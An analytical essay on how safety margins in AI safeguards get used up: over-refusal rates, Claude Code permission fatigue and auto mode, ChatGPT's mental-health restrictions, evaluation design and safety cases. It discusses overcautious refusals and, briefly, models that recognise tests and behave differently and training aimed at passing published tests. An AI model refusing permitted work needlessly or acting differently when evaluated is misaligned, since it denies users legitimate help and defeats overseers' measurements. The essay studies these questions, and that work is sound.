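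Users judge a safeguard by the refusals they see, and most of those can be mistaken even when the model refuses few harmless requests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sensitive requests are harmful. Fable 5.1 on claude.ai would refuse about 34 harmless requests and at most 10 harmful ones, so at least three-quarters of its refusals would be false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 were harmful and it refused nearly all of them, only about a quarter of its refusals would be false alarms. The same model could therefore seem overcautious to some users and sensible to others.

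The figures in the table also leave out the filters that Anthropic adds to its public models. Without them, Fable 5 refused one harmless request in 10,000. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the public version, about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to the older model. Another firm, Vals AI, found that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Not all of these were false alarms, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

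In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether this was recalibration. If 50 of every 1,000 blocks had stopped something dangerous, Anthropic could have removed 850 and still caught all 50, or let 40 of them through. An auditor would need to know how many dangerous requests the new filter misses.

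Anthropic kept what it calls a "wider safety margin" in Fable 5.1's cyberattack filter because the model is more capable. It acknowledges that the filter will keep blocking some harmless work while the company improves it, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

Anthropic originally hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Hedlund's visibility condition suggests that people would compensate less for a safeguard they can't see. But thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes an apology in which Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should know which safeguards are in place. Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms for a while, because it has to make safeguards broader when people can look for ways around them. Disclosing a safeguard may therefore make it more annoying as well as easier to notice.

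### Permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". Users approved 93% of the requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

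A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. Better evidence of how users review is that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They do object when a question seems worth their attention, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Many people stopped the permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, fatigue with the requests was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is the closest example in AI of people dropping a safeguard because they find it excessive, though some of them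 may have replaced it with another protection by working in an isolated environment where a bad command could do little damage.

Anthropic also tested how well people review commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

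The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a drop of about 70%. Boredom could explain this just as well as a belief that the requests were excessive, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who worked fastest. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users might block more of the dangerous commands.

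Anthropic published these results to support a product change. In August 2026, it announced that "auto mode", in which the filter reviews actions and the user no longer approves each one, would become the default for most individual and team plans.

The filter's design involves the same trade-off between caution and annoyance. In earlier tests, its first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which reconsiders every block, reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A filter misses everything when it is switched off, so if 11% of users turned off a filter with only the first stage and nobody turned off the two-stage filter, both would miss about 17% of dangerous actions overall. An 11% switch-off rate is plausible, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions started without permission checks. The two-stage filter's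 measured miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, however, so the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%.

Auto mode could also lead to risk compensation, because people who trust the filter may leave an agent running for hours. Anthropic presents this as a benefit and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. If harm per session fell by that much (62%) and people ran 25% more sessions, total harm would still fall by 52%, so the extra sessions would offset about 15% of the reduction. Both inputs are rough, since flagged sessions are not typical and the busiest teams may have adopted auto mode first.

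### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

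Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The experiment with paid testers makes this more plausible, because someone who gives up manual approval after 50 requests loses a check that was catching only about one dangerous command in twenty.

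The Decoder was more skeptical and concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions could also rise even if nobody watched more closely, because an agent that no longer asks first will do more things its user doesn't want. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of cases they wanted to add technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

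The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have preferred less supervision than others from the start.

Some of the added trust was probably justified because the tool had improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But programmers learn quickly whether an agent's code works and very slowly how often it deletes something important, so their experience supports more trust in its code than in its judgement about dangerous commands.

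Whether the change is offsetting therefore depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If an agent edits the wrong file, a user who interrupts a minute later can restore it, and watching may well be better than approving each step. If the agent sends confidential data to a public website, interrupting it a minute later can't undo the disclosure. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible. For those actions, dropping approval without replacing it with another check removes protection that interruptions can't provide.

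### ChatGPT's mental health restrictions

In autumn 2025, critics said ChatGPT endangered distressed users, and from September OpenAI tested a system that moved emotional or sensitive conversations to a stricter model, The Decoder reports. Other users complained that the chatbot had become less expressive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025).

On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had managed to "mitigate the serious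 mental health issues" and had new tools. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) adds that Altman planned to allow erotica for verified adults from around December.

The announcement reflects both beliefs that can use up a safety margin. Altman thought the restrictions were too strict for most users and that new protection made it safe to loosen them. If the new tools worked as well as he said, loosening the restrictions was recalibration, but the post gave no figures that would let an outsider check how well the tools worked. Competition may also have contributed. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, notes that rivals, including Elon Musk's xAI, had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots.

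Senator Josh Hawley seemed to dispute that ChatGPT had been restrictive. In a reply quoted by Sherwood News, he asked whether that was why it had been recommending that children harm themselves. OpenAI announced an eight-member expert council on well-being and AI at about the same time.

Removing a restriction can harm many people even when nearly everyone can do without it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom one in 1,000 is at serious risk, and a tool identifies 90% of those at risk. If the company keeps the restrictions only for the people the tool identifies, almost all users get a better product, but 10,000 people at serious risk lose their protection. Users who complain about excessive caution will mostly be right about themselves, but their complaints are weak evidence about those 10,000 people.

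In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with additional protections. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that the company was facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) mentions complaints alleging that ChatGPT drove some users to suicide. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teen version in October and called it an unacceptable risk.

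This sequence does not show that loosening the restrictions caused harm. Hawley's reply shows that people were already blaming ChatGPT for self-harm on the day of the announcement, before any change could have had an effect. Lawsuits can also take months to prepare, so a filing date is weak evidence of when the conversations took place. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need the rate of dangerous conversations before and after the change, separately for people the new tools identified and people they missed. The teen version does show that OpenAI was tightening safeguards for one group within a year of announcing it would relax them for most users.

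### Companies that modify a model

A company that builds on someone else's model can modify the model as well as complain about its safeguards. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model, whether by training it further or by building software around it. For example, a hospital supplier might adapt a general model to medical work. Such changes can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features.

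Some downstream developers weaken safeguards deliberately, possibly because they find them excessive. Others do it by accident while improving the model for a legitimate purpose. Such accidents reduce the safety margin even though nobody thought it was too large, so persuading people that the safeguard is necessary would not prevent them. Williams and colleagues add that downstream developers may know too little about the original model to recognise the risk, and its maker can't foresee every modification.

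A deployer can also end up with less protection without modifying the model. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in 94% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had claude.ai's instructions, but in only 60% without them. Both figures have wide margins of error, and Anthropic ran the tests without its additional production safeguards. Still, a company that builds a product on the model without those instructions and assumes it behaves as it does on claude.ai may be relying on protection it doesn't have. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards.

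### Testing what people believe about guardrails

None of these figures comes from an experiment in which researchers told some people that an AI system had guardrails and others that it had none. Anthropic's paid testers all worked under the same conditions. In its comparison of new and experienced users, people chose their own level of protection, which is also a weakness of most bicycle helmet studies.

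A small change to the experiment with paid testers would separate the effects of the two beliefs. Researchers could tell one group nothing about other safeguards, a second that a filter catches most dangerous commands, and a third that the permission requests are deliberately overcautious. All three groups would see the same requests, including one to run a dangerous command. If only the second group became less careful, that would point to risk compensation, whereas if only the third did, that would point to perceived conservatism.

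Such a study wouldn't need to be larger than the one Anthropic has already run. If 1,053 testers were divided equally among the three groups and 13.6% of the first group caught the command, the study would have about an 85% chance of detecting a drop to half the first group's rate in either of the other groups. Detecting smaller effects, or testing whether carelessness builds up over weeks of use, would require more people.

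## Evaluation designs that leave less to offset

Evaluators can choose how to build caution into a test and how much to reveal about that caution. Both choices affect how easily people can discount the result, although evaluators can't control what a developer's staff believe about the test.

### Hidden caution or a stated margin

An evaluator who is unsure how dangerous a model is can pick a pessimistic value for every uncertain quantity and report only the final figure. Readers then see a high estimate without knowing how much of it is caution. The evaluator can instead report a best estimate with its range of uncertainty, then add a safety margin and state its size.

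For years, American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals built hidden caution into their risk estimates. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that people spent all their time outdoors, and relied on data from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. The officials who set the rules usually saw only the final "plausible upper bound". Each assumption looks prudent on its own, but the errors multiply. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate will be 32 times the expected risk.

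The exaggeration also varies from one risk to another. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the estimate for A is twice the true value and the estimate for B is ten times the true value. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who trusts the estimates may ban the safer chemical. Similarly, an AI evaluator who makes more pessimistic assumptions in a biology test than in a cyberattack test could lead a developer's security staff to focus on the wrong problem.

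Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected officials to notice that the estimates were inflated and start discounting them, relying more on what industry could afford and on short-term politics. They gave no measurements of this, but an overcautious AI evaluation might provoke the same response.

Their remedy was to report several estimates, each with the probability that it is correct, and to base decisions on the average weighted by those probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes ten, the expected figure is 1.9, about a fifth of the cautious estimate but almost twice the most likely one. They admitted that nobody could calculate such probabilities objectively for the hardest steps, such as applying results from mice to humans, so regulators would have to ask several experts to estimate them. AI evaluators have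 the same difficulty when they estimate where danger begins.

AI evaluators who find an expected value too relaxed a standard for a catastrophe can still report it and be very cautious in setting the alert. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that one accident killing 1,000 people was worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but argued that anyone who thinks so should give the accident more weight in the decision without changing the estimate. An evaluator could likewise report that danger probably begins at 80, set the alert at 60, and explain that the 20-point margin is there because a mistake could be irreversible.

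A letter in reply, *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, disagreed that the official figures were inflated and insisted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. OSHA's director of health standards later disputed the charge of overcaution in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*. When specialists can't agree on whether an estimate contains any hidden caution, a development team is unlikely to correct for it accurately.

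### How stacked caution multiplies

Suppose an evaluator estimates the yearly harm from misuse of a model by multiplying three numbers: how many people try to misuse it, what share of them get past its safeguards, and how much harm each successful person causes. Each number is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that are as likely to be half the best guess as double it. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5.

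The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. A cautious evaluator who uses the 95th percentile for one input therefore multiplies its median by exp(1.645 × 0.5), or about 2.3. Doing this for all three inputs gives

exp(3 × 1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 12 times the median harm

But it is unlikely that all three inputs are so high at once. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total logarithm is 0.5 × √3, or 0.87, and the true 95th percentile is

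exp(1.645 × 0.87) ≈ 4 times the median harm

The evaluator's figure is 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which puts it at the 99.8th percentile. An evaluator who meant to leave a 1 in 20 chance of understating the harm has left a chance of about 1 in 450.

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Estimate, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile | Where the estimate really lies |
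|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 95th percentile |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 99th |
| 3 | 12 | 4.2 | 99.8th |
| 5 | 61 | 6.3 | 99.99th |

An evaluator who wants the 95th percentile of the total should set each of the three inputs at about its 83rd percentile, or simulate the whole calculation and take the 95th percentile of the results.

Stacking is less extreme when the inputs rise and fall together. Skilled attackers, for example, may be better both at getting past safeguards and at doing harm afterwards. If the correlation between each pair of the inputs' logarithms is 0.5, the stacked estimate lies at about the 98th percentile, and if it is 1, the estimate lies at exactly the 95th. An evaluator should therefore state how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

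Hidden stacking is especially dangerous when a team applies one discount to every test. Suppose its engineers learn that one evaluation overstated harm twelvefold, so they divide all later results by 12. If the next evaluation has only one cautious input, dividing by 12 gives them an estimate of a fifth of the median harm. In practice, this could lead to the over-correction described earlier, which left a developer worse off than an unbiased report would have. An evaluator can check for this by asking staff to estimate the harm for each test and comparing their answers with the evaluator's own best estimates before caution was added. If the ratio of the official figure to the staff's figure is the same for every test even though the amount of caution differs, the staff are applying a single discount.

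### When the margin becomes a target

The objection to stating the margin is that people will then try to use it. Drivers used the margin at junctions once they learned that all the lights stayed red for a moment. A development team told that it has 20 points to spare may likewise start planning to use them.

The later history of chemical regulation gives this worry some support. Resources' *Has risk assessment become too conservative*, written soon after the EPA decided in 1988 to rewrite its guidelines, reports that every proposed re-evaluation of a chemical up to then, including arsenic and dioxin, had lowered the risk figure, generally about tenfold. Honest reviews would mostly lower estimates that had been set deliberately high, so recalibration could explain the pattern, but so could companies pressing for reviews only where they expected a lower number. Distinguishing between these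 explanations would require knowing who asked for each review and whether anyone had re-examined the estimates most likely to be too low.

Stating the margin still seems the better choice for AI, because development teams know that evaluators are cautious, and if nobody tells them the size of the margin, they will guess it. The evaluator can make the margin harder to use up by listing what each part covers. If 8 of the 20 points allow for better tools, 7 for training between tests and 5 for safeguard failures, a team that wants to train for longer can see which protection it is asking to remove. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, could not find out why their predecessors had chosen a 2% margin.

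In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a related kind of disclosure. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but no law makes them disclose these as decisions. The proposed public taxonomy would make such choices visible without telling developers how to make them. It is untried and could fail if companies fill in the categories with standard phrases. An auditor would notice this because very different models would have nearly identical entries.

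When a stated margin has become a target, scores tend to cluster just below the alert threshold. If four successive models score 57, 59, 58 and 59 against a threshold of 60 while their training computation keeps growing, the evaluator should retest one of them with stronger tools and more attempts. A jump to 70 would mean the team had been using up the margin through the way it ran the test.

### A record of false alarms and misses

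Tornado warnings are the best-studied case of a cautious alarm that is usually wrong. About three-quarters of American warnings have been false alarms, and forecasters have long feared that people would stop taking shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The national ratio fell over the period, and they estimated that this alone reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

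These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the data did not capture. Later surveys asked residents directly, with mixed results. In one, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. In another, of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states, a county's false-alarm record made no difference to what people did. Both surveys found little relationship between people's impression of the local false-alarm rate and the actual rate.

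That last finding is the best reason for an AI evaluator to publish a record. Staff who remember two wasted weeks may believe nearly every alert is false, and nobody can correct them without figures. The record should list each alert, the result of the follow-up test, and any danger found in a model that had triggered no alert.

Suppose a test has produced 12 alerts, nine of them false. An engineer who sees only that figure will conclude that the test is wrong three times out of four. But if missing a real danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the three correct alerts prevented 150 units of harm and the nine false ones caused 9. If the record also includes misses, the engineer can see how much danger the test fails to detect.

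An evaluator under pressure to cut false alarms can raise the threshold for an alert. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that weather forecasters had raised their threshold for warnings, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms. In the 2009 study, however, false alarms and warning time had effects on casualties of about the same size, so accepting shorter warnings in return for fewer false alarms would not have reduced casualties. Only a more accurate test can reduce false alarms without adding misses.

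AI evaluators have far fewer alerts to learn from than weather forecasters. If three of a test's first four alerts turn out to be false, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of false alerts runs from 19% to 99%. The alerts are also hard to classify. A developer that adds safeguards after an alert will usually see no harm, whether or not the danger was real. Some alerts are never resolved, like those in the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described for its biology tests, so the record needs a category for them. A developer that wants the evaluation to look overcautious can count unresolved alerts as false, but outsiders can catch this by checking whether each alert labeled false had a follow-up test.

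### Letting accuracy set the margin

Banking regulators go further and adjust a bank's safety margin according to its record of failed forecasts. A bank that trades shares and bonds must hold capital to absorb losses, and it may use its own model to work out how much. The model produces a daily figure, the value-at-risk, that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. In 1996 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published the method for checking these models, in which a bank counts its "exceptions", the days when its loss exceeded that figure.

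The current rule, as the BIS sets it out, multiplies the bank's capital figure by a number that depends on how many exceptions the bank had over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

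An accurate model should have two or three exceptions a year. By chance alone, it will have five or more in about 11% of years, but ten or more only about once in 4,000 years. A model that is wrong twice as often as it should be will still land in the green zone about 44% of the time. The amber zone exists because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. The Saudi central bank (SAMA) explains in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* that amber results could come from either kind of model, and it encourages the bank being tested to present more information before supervisors act.

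In a simplified example, a bank's honest capital figure is $100 million, so it must normally hold $150 million. If it reports a figure 20% too low and its daily results follow a bell curve, it can expect about eight exceptions. It must then hold 1.88 times $80 million, which is again about $150 million. If it reports a figure 20% too high, it must hold $180 million, so it gains nothing from a 20% error in either direction. A smaller understatement can still lower the requirement, because a bank that reports 10% too little has about an even chance of staying in the green zone. A much larger understatement can also lower it if the multiplier is the only penalty, because the multiplier stops at 2.00. A bank that reported half the honest figure would have to hold only $100 million. It would also have about 30 exceptions, far into the red zone, so the rule depends on supervisors then making the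 bank repair or abandon its model.

An AI evaluator could copy the idea. Before each test, the team would write down a score that it is 95% sure the model won't exceed. Over 20 tests, an accurate team will be wrong about once on average, and has only a 7.5% chance of being wrong three or more times. After three wrong forecasts, the evaluator could lower the alert threshold from 60 to 55 until the team's forecasts improve. A team that thinks the evaluator is overcautious could earn trust by forecasting accurately. If a team consistently underestimated its models, its safety margin would grow without any argument about its motives.

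The banking rule shows that regulators can run such a scheme, but it is not evidence that the scheme would make AI safer. A team could cheat by forecasting a score of 100 every time, since that forecast can never be too low. A bank has no reason to inflate its forecasts, because a higher figure requires it to hold more capital. An AI evaluator would have to discourage high forecasts in a similar way, for example by requiring a full set of tests whenever a team's forecast is above 60. A long run without a failure also suggests padding, because an accurate team has only about a 5% chance of getting through 60 forecasts without one.

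The more serious limitation is that a team could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 or 65. The BIS keeps the multiplier at 1.50 even for a bank with no exceptions, and an AI evaluator should likewise set a minimum margin that applies however accurate the team's forecasts have been.

### Results before and after safeguards

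Many evaluations test a model only with its safeguards on or only with them off. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report both results. Testing without safeguards indicates how much harm someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing the safeguards, while testing with them indicates how much an ordinary user could do.

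The most useful information for this question is how the results with and without safeguards change together. Suppose a model without safeguards would enable 100 successful attacks a year, and its safeguards stop 90% of them, leaving 10. The next model would enable 200, and better safeguards stop 95%, which again leaves 10. A report that covers only the protected model would show no change, but both figures together show that the developer has used the whole benefit of the better safeguards to release a more dangerous model. The new safeguards would have cut the old model's total from 10 attacks to five, but the new model brings it back to 10, so the offset share is 100%. If an attacker defeats the safeguards completely, the harm will be twice what it would have been with the old model.

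Bowen and colleagues sort the possible results into four combinations of dangerous abilities and refusals. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe even if its developer publishes the weights. A model that lacks dangerous abilities but refuses few dangerous requests may be safe for now, though its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests may be suitable for controlled access if nobody can steal it. A model that has dangerous abilities and refuses few dangerous requests needs stronger safeguards before any release.

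*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) tried this on four models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated them equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from questions mild enough for the models to answer. They also chose their cut-offs arbitrarily, so the exercise demonstrates the method but is weak evidence of how safe the four models were.

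The idea predates these papers. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary of the first version of OpenAI's policy, describes a plan to test models both before and after adding safeguards. Carrying out such tests is harder than planning them. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests, and that Anthropic had not defined what it meant by a "low-refusal" version. If a supposedly unprotected model refuses a fifth of the questions, its score understates its ability and the safety margin is smaller than it looks. Readers can detect this if the developer publishes the refusal rate next to the score.

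The result with safeguards on can also mislead, because some models recognise tests and behave differently during them, and because it covers only the attacks that testers thought of. Testers may have little time to think of more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single shared connection with limits on use. A developer should therefore report how long the testers had and how many attempts they made.

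### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

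A sceptical team may resent a test with a fixed alert threshold. A safety case instead requires the team to make its own argument, so if it thinks danger begins at 95, it can say so but must show why. A safety case also reveals when several teams are relying on the same margin, because the training, testing and security staff must all describe how much of it they are using.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply the idea to training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep producing new complications. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond.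 Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff find a problem that may invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, they must start a plan to pause every affected run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

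The guidelines also call for training to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. Staff then can't simply ignore an alert, but they can still acknowledge it without reading it. The monitoring system is meant to miss as little as possible, so it will probably raise many false alarms. Staff may come to acknowledge alerts without checking them, much as the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Signs of this would be that staff acknowledge alerts within seconds and almost never act on them. OpenAI could check by planting a few realistic alerts and counting how many its staff investigate.

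A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the concern applies to any procedure that relies on employees to criticise a project their managers want to finish. If a year of dissenting reports never changes a safety case and no reviewer ever uses the veto, either the projects were all safe or the procedure has become a formality. An outsider could find out which by giving an independent team the same evidence and comparing its risk estimates with the internal dissenters' estimates.

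Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can work yet. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies would then keep taking the same risks, but with the reviewers' approval. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is a bad plan even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. This is a good argument for keeping a separate margin alongside the safety case, but a weaker one against writing safety cases, since a driver with a margin still has to estimate where the edge is.

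In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that developers' claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, although much of the discussion about outside evaluators concerns how they could verify those claims. Evaluators should first produce much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which they seldom learn about privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators themselves, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

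Publishing the evidence for an alert threshold directly addresses the perception that it is overcautious, because an engineer who thinks the threshold is too low can examine the reasons for it and challenge the weakest ones. It does much less to reduce competitive pressure.

Evaluators also have reasons not to publish everything. In an investigation of the Hugging Face incident that Cotra discusses, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Companies need to protect trade secrets, and a developer that knows the exact questions in a test can train a model to pass it. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing most of the questions and keeping the rest secret. If earlier models scored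 the same on the published and secret questions of a dangerous-ability test, but a new model scores 40 on the published ones and 60 on the secret ones, the published score no longer measures what the model can do.

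## Governance rules that protect the margin

Even if an evaluator publishes its reasons for setting an alert at 60, the training team may ask to move it to 75. AI safety rules must specify who decides on such requests, what evidence they need, and who is told of the decision.

| Arrangement | Who can lower the margin | Evidence needed | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | The team or its managers | Whatever convinces them | Possibly nobody outside |
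| Internal approval with a public change log | Senior leaders | Reasons they are willing to publish | Everyone, usually afterwards |
| Outside review | Senior leaders once a reviewer has reported, or the reviewer if it has a veto | Enough to satisfy someone who gains less from a release | The reviewer beforehand, the public if the reviewer may publish |
| Law that requires approval | A regulator | The standard in the regulation | The regulator beforehand, often the public too |

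Letting the developer decide whether to raise a threshold is quick, and its staff know the model best, but they also gain from a higher threshold. Even honest managers can make the developer less safe if they review only the thresholds that annoy people. Suppose ten thresholds contain honest mistakes, with five too strict and five too lax. Staff complain about the strict ones because those delay their work, and managers correct all five. Each correction is sound, but the five thresholds that are still wrong are all too lax.

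METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight, and a protocol for updates, among the features that developers' frameworks share. A public change log lets outsiders compare the date of each change with the reasons for it. But the log covers only the written policy, so it won't show when a team gives a model fewer attempts at a test.

Legally requiring developers to get approval before they reduce a safety margin protects it most, but causes delay. American nuclear owners needed the regulator's consent before they could use a smaller margin, even though they had experiments to support the change. A regulator that can't judge the evidence would either refuse everything or approve whatever it received.

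### When a weak standard lowers safety

It also matters whom a rule binds. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
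3. The developer builds the system and pays for whatever safety it adds.
4. The specialist adds more safety at its own expense, and the product goes on sale.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the cost of each company's contribution rises with the square of that contribution:

developer's payoff = *δ* × *r* × final safety − *c*₀ × (developer's contribution)²

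specialist's payoff = (1 − *δ*) × *r* × final safety − *c*₁ × (specialist's contribution)²

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the costs. With illustrative values of *δ* = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *c*₀ = *c*₁ = 1, each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.5 units of safety, the point at which adding a little more would cost as much as it earns. The product reaches a safety of 1.0, and each company's payoff is 0.75.

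Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.8, which is below the product's current level. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even if it starts from nothing, so the developer contributes nothing and earns 0.80 instead of 0.75. Safety falls by a fifth, because the specialist does all the work and stops at 0.8. Going further would cost the specialist more than it would earn.

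The table shows this rule and three others, all with an equal revenue split. In the full model, however, the companies bargain over the split once they know the rules.

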